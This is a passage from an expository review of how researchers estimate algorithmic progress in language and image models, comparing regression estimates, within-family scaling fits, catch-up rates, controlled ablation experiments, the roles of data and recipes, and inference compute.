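Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to text. They gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and ended up with 231 that had all the necessary numbers. Performance was the loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from a known scaling law:

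$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable settings), $D$ is the amount of training text, and $E$ is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text. To include progress, they replaced $N$ and $D$ with effective amounts that grow every year:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{n t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{d t}$$

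Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so effective compute grows at the rate $n + d$ when actual compute is constant, and it doubles every $\ln 2/(n+d)$ years. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The ten best versions together gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

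Ho and colleagues got the paper's best-known number by extending this trend from 2014 to 2023. They wrote that better training methods had improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. They estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, with physical compute accounting for 58% of the doublings in effective compute.

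The factor of 22,000 is much less certain than the doubling time, because any error in the doubling time compounds over nine years. A doubling time of 8.4 months would give a factor of only 7,400. The interval for the preferred version gives factors from about 190 to 17 million. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive, and no comparison in their data shows a saving of even 10,000 times. They also warned that some recent improvements may do little for small models, which Gundlach and colleagues later tested by experiment.

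They also estimated that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, needed 7.2 times less compute than earlier designs, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That saving equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. When they fitted only the models that were not transformers, the central estimate of the doubling time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that methods got worse, so this half of the data was not enough to establish that there had been any progress.

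### Why date and compute are hard to separate

Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, the same problem as in Thompson and colleagues' chess data. Suppose compute grew at exactly the same rate $h$ every year, so that $\ln F = ht$ plus a constant. The first equation in this section then becomes

$$P = (kh + g)\,t + \text{constant}$$

The data show only the total yearly gain, $s = kh + g$. Every value of $k$ fits equally well, but each implies a different saving, because

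$$\frac{g}{k} = \frac{s}{k} - h$$

If a score rises by 5 points a year while training compute grows tenfold, and tenfold compute alone adds 4 points, better methods add the remaining point. They therefore reduce the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8, per year. If tenfold compute adds only 2 points, better methods add 3, and the reduction is a factor of $10^{3/2}$, or about 32, per year.

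Researchers publish both small and large models in the same year, and a regression can use the differences between them to estimate $k$. The estimate is less certain when models from the same year are similar in size. Ho and colleagues list the correlation between model size and publication year among the limitations of their work.

### When some labs have better methods

The differences within a year can also mislead. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that Ho and colleagues assume that every lab has equally good methods in a given year. Some labs have better methods than others, and labs choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

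If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, the regression attributes the benefit of their methods to size. It then overestimates the value of compute and underestimates the yearly saving. The errors are reversed if labs with weaker methods compensate by using more compute. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. The second might arise because a company with much better methods than its rivals stops at a modest scale when it is already ahead.

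He works out the size of the error for a simpler case in which loss depends only on the amount of training text. Let $v$ be the variance in $\ln D$ that remains after removing its trend over time, and $c$ the covariance between $\ln D$ and how far a lab's methods are ahead of the average for that year. With enough data, the regression finds

$$\frac{\text{estimated } \beta}{\text{true } \beta} = 1 + \frac{c}{v}$$

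When dates and sizes move closely together, $v$ is small, so even a weak correlation between size and quality causes a large error. Whitfill simulated this with the real dates and dataset sizes that Ho and colleagues had collected. He set true progress at 45% a year, and the regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between size and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that these numbers depend on how much he assumed labs differ.

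There is some evidence of a large error in the real data. In experiments that changed only the scale of training and kept the method fixed, $\beta$ was about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has $\beta$ in its denominator, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the rate may be about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

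But under Whitfill's own formulas, selection can't explain the whole gap. A bias strong enough to cut $\beta$ by a factor of nine would also exaggerate the effect of the date, and the two errors multiply. True progress could then be positive only if the estimated growth rate of data efficiency were more than eight times the growth rate of the datasets. Whitfill puts Ho and colleagues' estimate at roughly 0.9 a year in logarithms, so the datasets would have to have grown by less than 12% a year, and they almost certainly grew much faster. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill accepts that the two results could differ for many reasons.

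### Measuring the value of compute within a model family

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and three co-authors dealt with the correlation by estimating $k$ separately, using families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. Within such a family, better methods can't explain why the larger models do better.

They first needed a measure of performance that covers both weak and strong models, since most benchmarks are soon either too easy or too hard to be useful. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability exceeds the difficulty. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed

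$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ is now capability and $b$ measures the quality of a model's methods and data.

Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average $k$ of 0.168. With $k$ known, every other model with a compute estimate has its own $b$, equal to $C - k \ln F$. Among the most capable models of their time, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly compute-saving factor is therefore

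$$e^{0.297/0.168} = e^{1.77} \approx 6$$

The result depends heavily on which generation supplies $k$:

| Source of $k$ | $k$ | Yearly rise in $b$ | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

A low $k$ raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of the improvement, so $b$ has to rise faster, and that rise is then divided by a smaller number. In the formula $s/k - h$, $s$ is 0.55, the yearly rise in frontier capability, and $h$ is 1.61, the natural logarithm of the International AI Safety Report's fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The yearly factor is then $e^{0.55/k - 1.61}$, or about 3 for a $k$ of 0.20, 5 for 0.168 and 20 for 0.12. Most of the difference between the rows of the table comes from $k$.

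The full range of 1 to 50 may still be too narrow, because the intervals reflect how irregularly $b$ rose over time but not the uncertainty in $k$, which was estimated from four models. Ho, Denain and their co-authors were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but they could not explain it and had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried to estimate $k$ from all the models at once. A fit of capability to compute alone gave a $k$ of 0.22 and a yearly saving factor of 2.7. This $k$ is too high, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and better designed. A fit that included the date implied a $k$ of about 0.12 and gave a yearly saving factor of 20, more than seven times as large.

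Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of performance. The research organisation METR calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. If $H$ is this horizon and $\gamma$ is the growth in $\ln H$ per unit of log compute, the logarithm of the yearly factor is

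$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{d\ln H}{dt} - \frac{d\ln F}{dt}$$

The estimate is again $s/k - h$. Whitfill and colleagues found a $\gamma$ of 0.454 from Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The result was 1.265, or a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

Llama 3.1 is used in estimating both the factor of 20 on the benchmark scale and the factor of 3.5 here. The two estimates differ because the papers report different rates of improvement in models. The effect of compute is almost the same in both: *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that one unit of capability adds 3.69 to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a $k$ of 0.12 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.44. The yearly rise of 0.55 units is equivalent to a time horizon that doubles about every four months, while METR's series from 2019 to 2025 doubles about every seven. With a doubling time of four months, Whitfill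 and colleagues' formula would give a factor of roughly 20.

### Catching up with a level already reached

These are all estimates of how far an old method would have to scale up to match a new one. It is easier to observe how much compute later models need to reach a level of performance that an earlier model has already reached.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published an estimate of this kind in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, five points apart, Scher picked the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models on a graph of log compute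 against date gives the saving for that level.

The median saving was a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the slopes gave a factor of 57, which Scher rounded to 60, but this average depends heavily on one level. At 45 points, six models released over less than seven months gave a factor of 30,000 a year. Without that level, the same weights give a factor of about 25, so the median seems the better summary. Taking other evidence into account, Scher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

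Slopes over short periods can be very misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, per year.

Catch-up rates correspond to Christiano's first match between chess engines, at the old level of performance. The regressions estimate frontier rates, which correspond to his second match, at the new level. Nobody has trained a 2012 network with a 2025 compute budget, so estimating the frontier rate requires extrapolating a scaling curve.

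Either the catch-up rate or the frontier rate can be faster. Developers who follow can learn from the leader's methods, and they know that the level is possible. They can also train on the leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI, in a 2026 review of the evidence in its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and needed 3% of its training compute. That 3% does not include the compute for training BERT itself. Distillation can therefore produce a fast catch-up rate without helping anyone build a model better than the best existing one. At the frontier, returns to compute may diminish so steeply that an old method could match a new one only with an enormous amount of compute, which would make the frontier rate faster.

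A wasteful first model also makes catch-up look faster. If the first developer to reach a level used five times as much compute as the best methods of the day required, and methods then improved threefold in a year, the measured saving would be 15-fold. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were such models and were responsible for the result. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got an average of 44 and a median of 16. Shah then withdrew the claim, though he still considered the change in the average significant for so few models.

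Shah had other reasons to think the estimate was too high. Developers may tune later models more closely to benchmarks, and test questions may leak into training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, and a comparison of training compute alone leaves out the extra running compute this uses. Scher added that some companies do not publish enough to estimate their compute. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute, and including it might have made the slope at that level less steep.

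Their forecasts were close despite the argument. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Shah predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about $3 \times 10^{23}$, a 13-fold saving, with an 80% interval of about 4 to 63. He also agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for catch-up.

### Estimates in 2026 and the role of better data

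A regression credits the date with everything that improves over time, except for the quantities it includes separately. None of these estimates includes the quality of the training data as a separate quantity, so all of them count better data as algorithmic progress. They differ more in how they treat post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or reasons through problems:

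| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 | Not relevant to these image classifiers |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | Excluded |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2 to 37 | Partly included |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1 to 50 | Partly included; known distilled models removed |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (Scher's forecast) | Partly included |

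Epoch AI's review gives a much wider interval for Ho and colleagues' estimate, from 1.5 to 64, based on updated data. The reviewer, who co-wrote that paper, describes Whitfill's criticism as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The review's best guess for current progress is a factor of 10 a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is a personal judgement, not a new calculation, and the reviewer admits it might change from day to day.

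*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, begins with three halving times that appear to agree: about 8 months from Ho and colleagues, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the prices of running models. This is weaker support than three matching measurements would be, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price estimate concerns the compute used to run models, not to train them.

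A simple comparison in Epoch AI's review also suggests that the yearly saving is less than a factor of 10. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Given how much MMLU scores usually rise with extra compute, the difference implies that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

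A factor of 10 a year would also mean a millionfold saving between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. The reviewer doubts that changes in network design and training algorithms could explain so much, and suggests that most of the saving came from better data. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to heavily processed text, often generated by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. But the reviewer is not convinced that data explains all of the saving, because some studies found fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic text.

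## Retraining old and new methods at several scales

A published score for an old network reflects the data, settings and training time that its developers chose. Researchers who retrain old and new designs themselves can keep these conditions more nearly equal and record performance throughout training. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown made an early controlled measurement of this kind by counting the operations that image classifiers needed to reach the final accuracy of AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of photographs. Reaching that accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

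### Fewer epochs and cheaper epochs

A network can reach a given accuracy with less compute by making fewer passes through the training images, called epochs, or by doing fewer operations in each epoch. The total saving is the product of the two:

| Network | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from cheaper epochs | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
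| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed far fewer epochs than AlexNet, although each epoch took 2.6 times as much compute. EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 epochs instead of AlexNet's 90, with half the compute per epoch. Hernandez and Brown relied on EfficientNet's developers for its training compute, so the last step, from a 25-fold to a 44-fold efficiency gain over AlexNet, is less controlled than the others.

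A more accurate network can also score worse on this measure. VGG-11's final accuracy was higher than AlexNet's, but it needed more compute to reach any accuracy that AlexNet could reach, so its compute-saving factor was below 1.

The factor of 44 depends heavily on where AlexNet's training ends. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the factor would have been 30. AlexNet's learning curve is nearly flat at the end, so slightly lowering the reference level cuts its compute by almost a third. The newer networks pass both levels early in training, when they are still improving quickly, so their compute falls much less.

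The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, mattered even more. Under the standard schedule it fell tenfold after 30 epochs, and many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy in the 31st. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drop with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. Treating AlexNet differently is less unfair than it looks, because its compute is counted to the end of training, where the schedule seems to make little difference. But few people would call the new schedule an advance, and it changed the result about as much as a new network design did.

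Other choices probably make the estimate of 44 too low. Developers had tuned the newer networks for their final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's 79.1% quickly. Some networks were also larger than they needed to be for that accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a network from 2015, to a more suitable size, it needed 2.1 times less compute.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" also tests a harder target, ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. The compute needed to match it fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months, compared with every 16 months at AlexNet's level. The agreement is encouraging, but the paper describes this check as shallow, and progress on other tasks was faster. In machine translation, the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier and 9 times less than one from the year before.

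### Changing one part at a time

Hernandez and Brown credited the saving to a handful of ideas but did not measure most of them separately. Gundlach and colleagues attempted separate measurements for language models in a paper that first appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern part with an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could achieve.

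| Part of the model | Older and newer version | Compute-saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | After each layer; before each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD; AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which represents word order | Sinusoidal; rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, a simple non-linear step within each layer | GeLU; SwiGLU | 1.17 |
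| Learning-rate schedule | Three schedules from the past decade | Under 1.05 |

Papers that introduce a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculated a gain of 1.7 times from the original results for rotary encoding, in which a model with 65 million parameters did about as well as one with 110 million after the same number of steps. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 1.44 times and cite another comparison with a gain of only 1.1 to 1.3 times.

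The full set of changes from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main design for language before the transformer, to a modern transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings measured separately for each change gives a factor of 21.7. Most of the difference comes from four changes made to the transformer since 2017. Based on the separate measurements, these four should save a factor of 3.55, but a model that reverted all of them at once needed only 1.33 times as much compute.

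Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern network depend on one another. An old part may work worse in a modern network than it did with its original counterparts. Replacing one part at a time would then exaggerate each part's contribution.

The estimated size of this effect depends on how one reads the curves, though. The factor of 1.33 comes from lines fitted through models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 for the same four changes, much closer to the predicted 3.55. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the fitted lines give 7.9 and the individual runs 5.9.

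Sanderson and colleagues found that the savings from separate modifications nearly multiply when combined. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and counted the steps a modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two at the lowest loss it did reach.

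| Change | Factor at 50 million parameters | Factor at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multiplying the separate factors for the first three changes gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, only slightly more than the savings from making the changes together. FlashAttention saves almost no operations, but it moves less data around the chip, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

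Sanderson and colleagues call layer normalisation and rotary encoding compute-independent, meaning that they help at every scale. They help at both sizes here, but the joint saving fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. A small experiment could therefore overstate how much these changes save in a large model.

They call the last two changes compute-dependent because each alters how the model relates words to one another in a way that should help larger models. The evidence for this is weak. Both changes went from harmful in the smaller model to roughly neutral in the larger one, but neither became useful. The larger model's results are also inconsistent. Both modified versions ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, so by the paper's own method their factors should have been at least 1. Two sizes this close together can't show what happens with a thousand times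 the compute, especially since 50,000 steps is far short of the about 600,000 that the full-size model needs to finish learning.

### A saving that grows with compute

A new method can improve performance in two ways that look alike at a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models capability as $k \ln F + b$, where $F$ is training compute. If a method raises $b$, it reduces the compute needed for a given capability by the same factor at every scale. If it raises $k$, that factor grows with compute. The estimate of a sixfold yearly saving in compute assumes that all progress raises $b$. Testing this assumption would require measuring the gain at several fixed compute budgets, which Ho, Denain and their co-authors left for future work.

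Gundlach and colleagues ran such a test for loss. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with up to about 20 million, on the same web text. For each design, they fitted the equation

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The LSTM had $A = 39.7$ and $\alpha = 0.067$, and the modern transformer had $A = 86.2$ and $\alpha = 0.093$. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-saving factor:

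$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.067} \times C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1}$$

The exponent on the right is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the saving by $10^{0.39}$, or about 2.4. In the measurements, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less at 4.4. Getting from 5.3 to 4.4 takes the transformer about 27 times as much compute, so the saving should grow by a factor of $27^{0.39}$, or 3.6, which is close to the measured factor of 3.7.

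The other strongly scale-dependent improvement is a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Chinchilla's equation for loss is correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following the older advice. Their formula gives:

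| Training compute (operations) | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 2.6 |
| $10^{18}$ | 1.1 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.2 |
| $10^{22}$ | 3.4 |
| $10^{23}$ | 7.3 |

The saving is almost zero in the range where Kaplan and colleagues had tested their advice, and it grows steadily at larger scales. An experiment at $10^{18}$ operations would have shown almost none of the benefit. Some of this progress came from correcting a mistake, so a developer who had never followed the 2020 advice would have gained less.

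### From small experiments to a total for 2023

To estimate the total for 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of 2023 models. This gave a 3,360-fold reduction in the compute needed, or about 2.1-fold a year. The Chinchilla rule and the move from LSTMs to transformers account for 88% of the reduction on a log scale. Together they contribute a factor of about $3{,}360^{0.88}$, or 1,270, which leaves a factor of only 2.7 for everything else. This remainder is the product of 1.33 for the four newer transformer changes and 2 for mixture-of-experts, a design in which each word uses only a few of the network's many parts. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of 2 from other papers.

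The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from published models. Better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and many small improvements that nobody tested could explain at least part of the gap.

But the total of 3,360 is very uncertain, and the paper's first version put it at 6,930. The largest transformer in the experiments used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The paper puts the compute frontier at $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 2025, with growth of 4.2 times a year, which implies about $10^{22}$ in 2023. The extrapolation therefore covers a roughly 50,000-fold increase in compute.

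A small error in slope has a large effect over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured losses at $10^{16}$ operations unchanged, the total saving ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more sensible because the curves behind the wider one no longer match the losses in the experiments. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the saving.

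The same caution applies to changes that look independent of scale. The transformer with four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference as negligible, and in their experiments it is. But if the difference is real, the saving from those four changes would double as compute grows from $10^{15}$ to $10^{22}$ operations.

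### Whether the old method had a fair chance

A poorly tuned baseline makes a new method look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues began with LSTM settings from before the transformer, including dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout helps when a model sees the same small dataset many times, but these models had plenty of text. Removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is worth

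$$\left(\frac{6.5 - 1.9}{5.9 - 1.9}\right)^{1/0.067} \approx 8$$

times as much compute. A single setting was therefore worth as much as the entire measured saving of 7.9 at the higher loss. If they had left dropout on, they might have reported a saving of about 60.

Optimisers are a similar example. Researchers long thought SGD was far worse than Adam, the method behind AdamW, for training transformers. In these experiments, SGD did perform very badly with batches of more than 128 examples per training step, but the gap shrank to 1.67 with a batch of 64 and settings from a more recent study.

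Gundlach and colleagues made a reasonable effort to treat LSTMs and transformers equally. They tested eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes for every design, and confirmed that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version. But they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Their LSTM also learned from connections across only 32 tokens at a time, although the passages were 128 tokens long. This setting, taken from an earlier LSTM training setup, may have held back the larger models more than the smaller ones.

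If poor tuning makes the LSTM need twice as much compute at every size, the correct total is half the estimate. If the loss from poor tuning grows with size, the LSTM's curve is too flat, and the error in the extrapolation grows with every further doubling of compute.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, who also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But Bansal and colleagues found that translation models with and without LSTM parts benefit similarly from more data. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the transformer's advantage grows within the tested range, but much less safe to assume that it keeps growing at the same rate for another five orders of magnitude.

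### One series of models, two growth rates

A scale-dependent saving has no single rate of growth. Suppose a series of modern transformers with mixture-of-experts all use the same methods, but each is trained with more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that their compute-saving factor over LSTMs would grow by 63% a year if compute grew at its historical pace. (The fitted exponents above would give about 75%.) At 63%, a factor of 1,000 in one year would become 1,630 in the next and about 2,660 in the year after, without any improvement in the methods.

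When the same models are compared with dense transformers, which use the whole network for every word, the compute-saving factor is 2 every year, so its growth rate is zero. Both calculations are correct. They differ because LSTMs fall further behind as the reference level rises, much as a chess engine with a constant rating lead can have a growing compute-saving factor. Comparing current methods with recent ones, rather than with LSTMs, is the better way to measure how quickly current methods are improving.

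However, the zero follows from Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that mixture-of-experts saves a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates, a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ operations and a factor of 20 at $10^{20}$. The estimates differ in size, but in both the saving grows with compute. If so, the factor over dense transformers would also rise from year to year without any new ideas.

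This affects the yearly rates from published models, because a regression can attribute savings to the passage of time when they appeared only because compute grew. Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate the size of the effect. With the historical growth in compute, the saving from 2017 to 2025 was a factor of 21,400, or one doubling every 7 months. If compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ operations, the saving would have been a factor of 155, or one doubling every 13 months. Most of that smaller saving comes from the switch to the transformer.

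Progress might slow sharply if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a simple model in which capability is $A \times T$, up to a maximum of $T^2$, where $T is training compute and $A$ is the quality of the methods. With $T$ fixed at 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further has no effect unless $T$ also increases.

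But Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the experimental results. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were limited for a long time, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The scaling experiments can't settle this because they don't include the methods researchers would have developed under such a limit.

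Forethought adds that larger experiments may make scale-dependent improvements easier to discover. If a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1,000, even a bad implementation that loses nine tenths of the saving is clearly better than the old design. But researchers may easily reject a design that saves only a factor of 2, because they have tuned the old one more carefully. The past rate of progress at a fixed, small amount of compute may therefore be a poor guide to progress at a fixed, large amount.

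All of these curves measure loss before post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks also works better in larger models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it. Nobody has yet published a curve for this kind of reinforcement learning like the one for LSTMs and transformers.

### Better data or better recipes

The experiments so far kept the training data fixed, but better data may account for much of the compute saving in published models. In September 2026, researchers reported an experiment that varied the training recipe (network design, optimiser and settings) and the data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly documented recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains web pages linked from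 Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and was filtered with much more sophisticated methods.

The researchers trained models with $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, and tried all 49 combinations of recipe and data at about $3 \times 10^{18}$. They could not use loss as the reference level because the models were trained on different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

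At $10^{19}$ operations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined savings. This supports the suspicion that estimates of "algorithmic" progress include a lot of progress in data.

Multiplying the two savings gives 44, but the researchers measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. They concluded that recipes and data hardly interact, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. The compute savings may still not multiply, since a point on the benchmarks can correspond to different amounts of compute at different score levels. The researchers also trained each of the 49 combinations only once.

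The starting year favours data because GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest known improvement in network design. If it had started with an LSTM, the saving from recipes would probably have been larger than the saving from data. The comparison also captures little of the benefit from the many later recipe changes that keep very large training runs stable, because training at $10^{19}$ operations is usually stable anyway.

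Larger models may benefit less from filtering. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so the choice of text matters a great deal, while a large model has room for mediocre text as well. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model may have to be trained on it many times. Forethought cites evidence that the benefit of filtering shrinks with compute, until unfiltered text works best. Data still mattered in a larger comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations. Most of the common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, and the developers of the best one claimed that it needed a tenth of the compute.

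The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and court documents, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is partly because the benchmark questions use ordinary English prose, and many of the Pile's sources contain little of it. A programming benchmark might well have reversed the order and changed the estimated saving from data.

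## Estimating savings in the compute needed to run language models

Estimates based on training compute leave out the compute needed to run a model. Researchers can compare two language models on this by dividing the compute the older one needs per task by the compute the newer one needs per task for the same score.

### Running compute per task

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The active parameters are those the model uses for that token, which in a mixture-of-experts design are only a fraction of the total. This gives

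$$\text{running compute per task} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens per task}$$

The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which becomes significant in very long texts.

Suppose an older model has 70 billion active parameters and uses 1,000 tokens per task, or $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. A newer model reaches the same score with 7 billion active parameters, but uses 4,000 tokens because it reasons at length, or $5.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations. The newer model is a tenth of the size, but the compute-saving factor is only 2.5. If it used more than 10,000 tokens per task, it would need more compute than the older model.

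Estimating token use requires many tasks, with several runs of each. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) studied coding agents, which are models that work through a programming job in many steps. It found that their token use varied widely between tasks and between runs, and that runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often.

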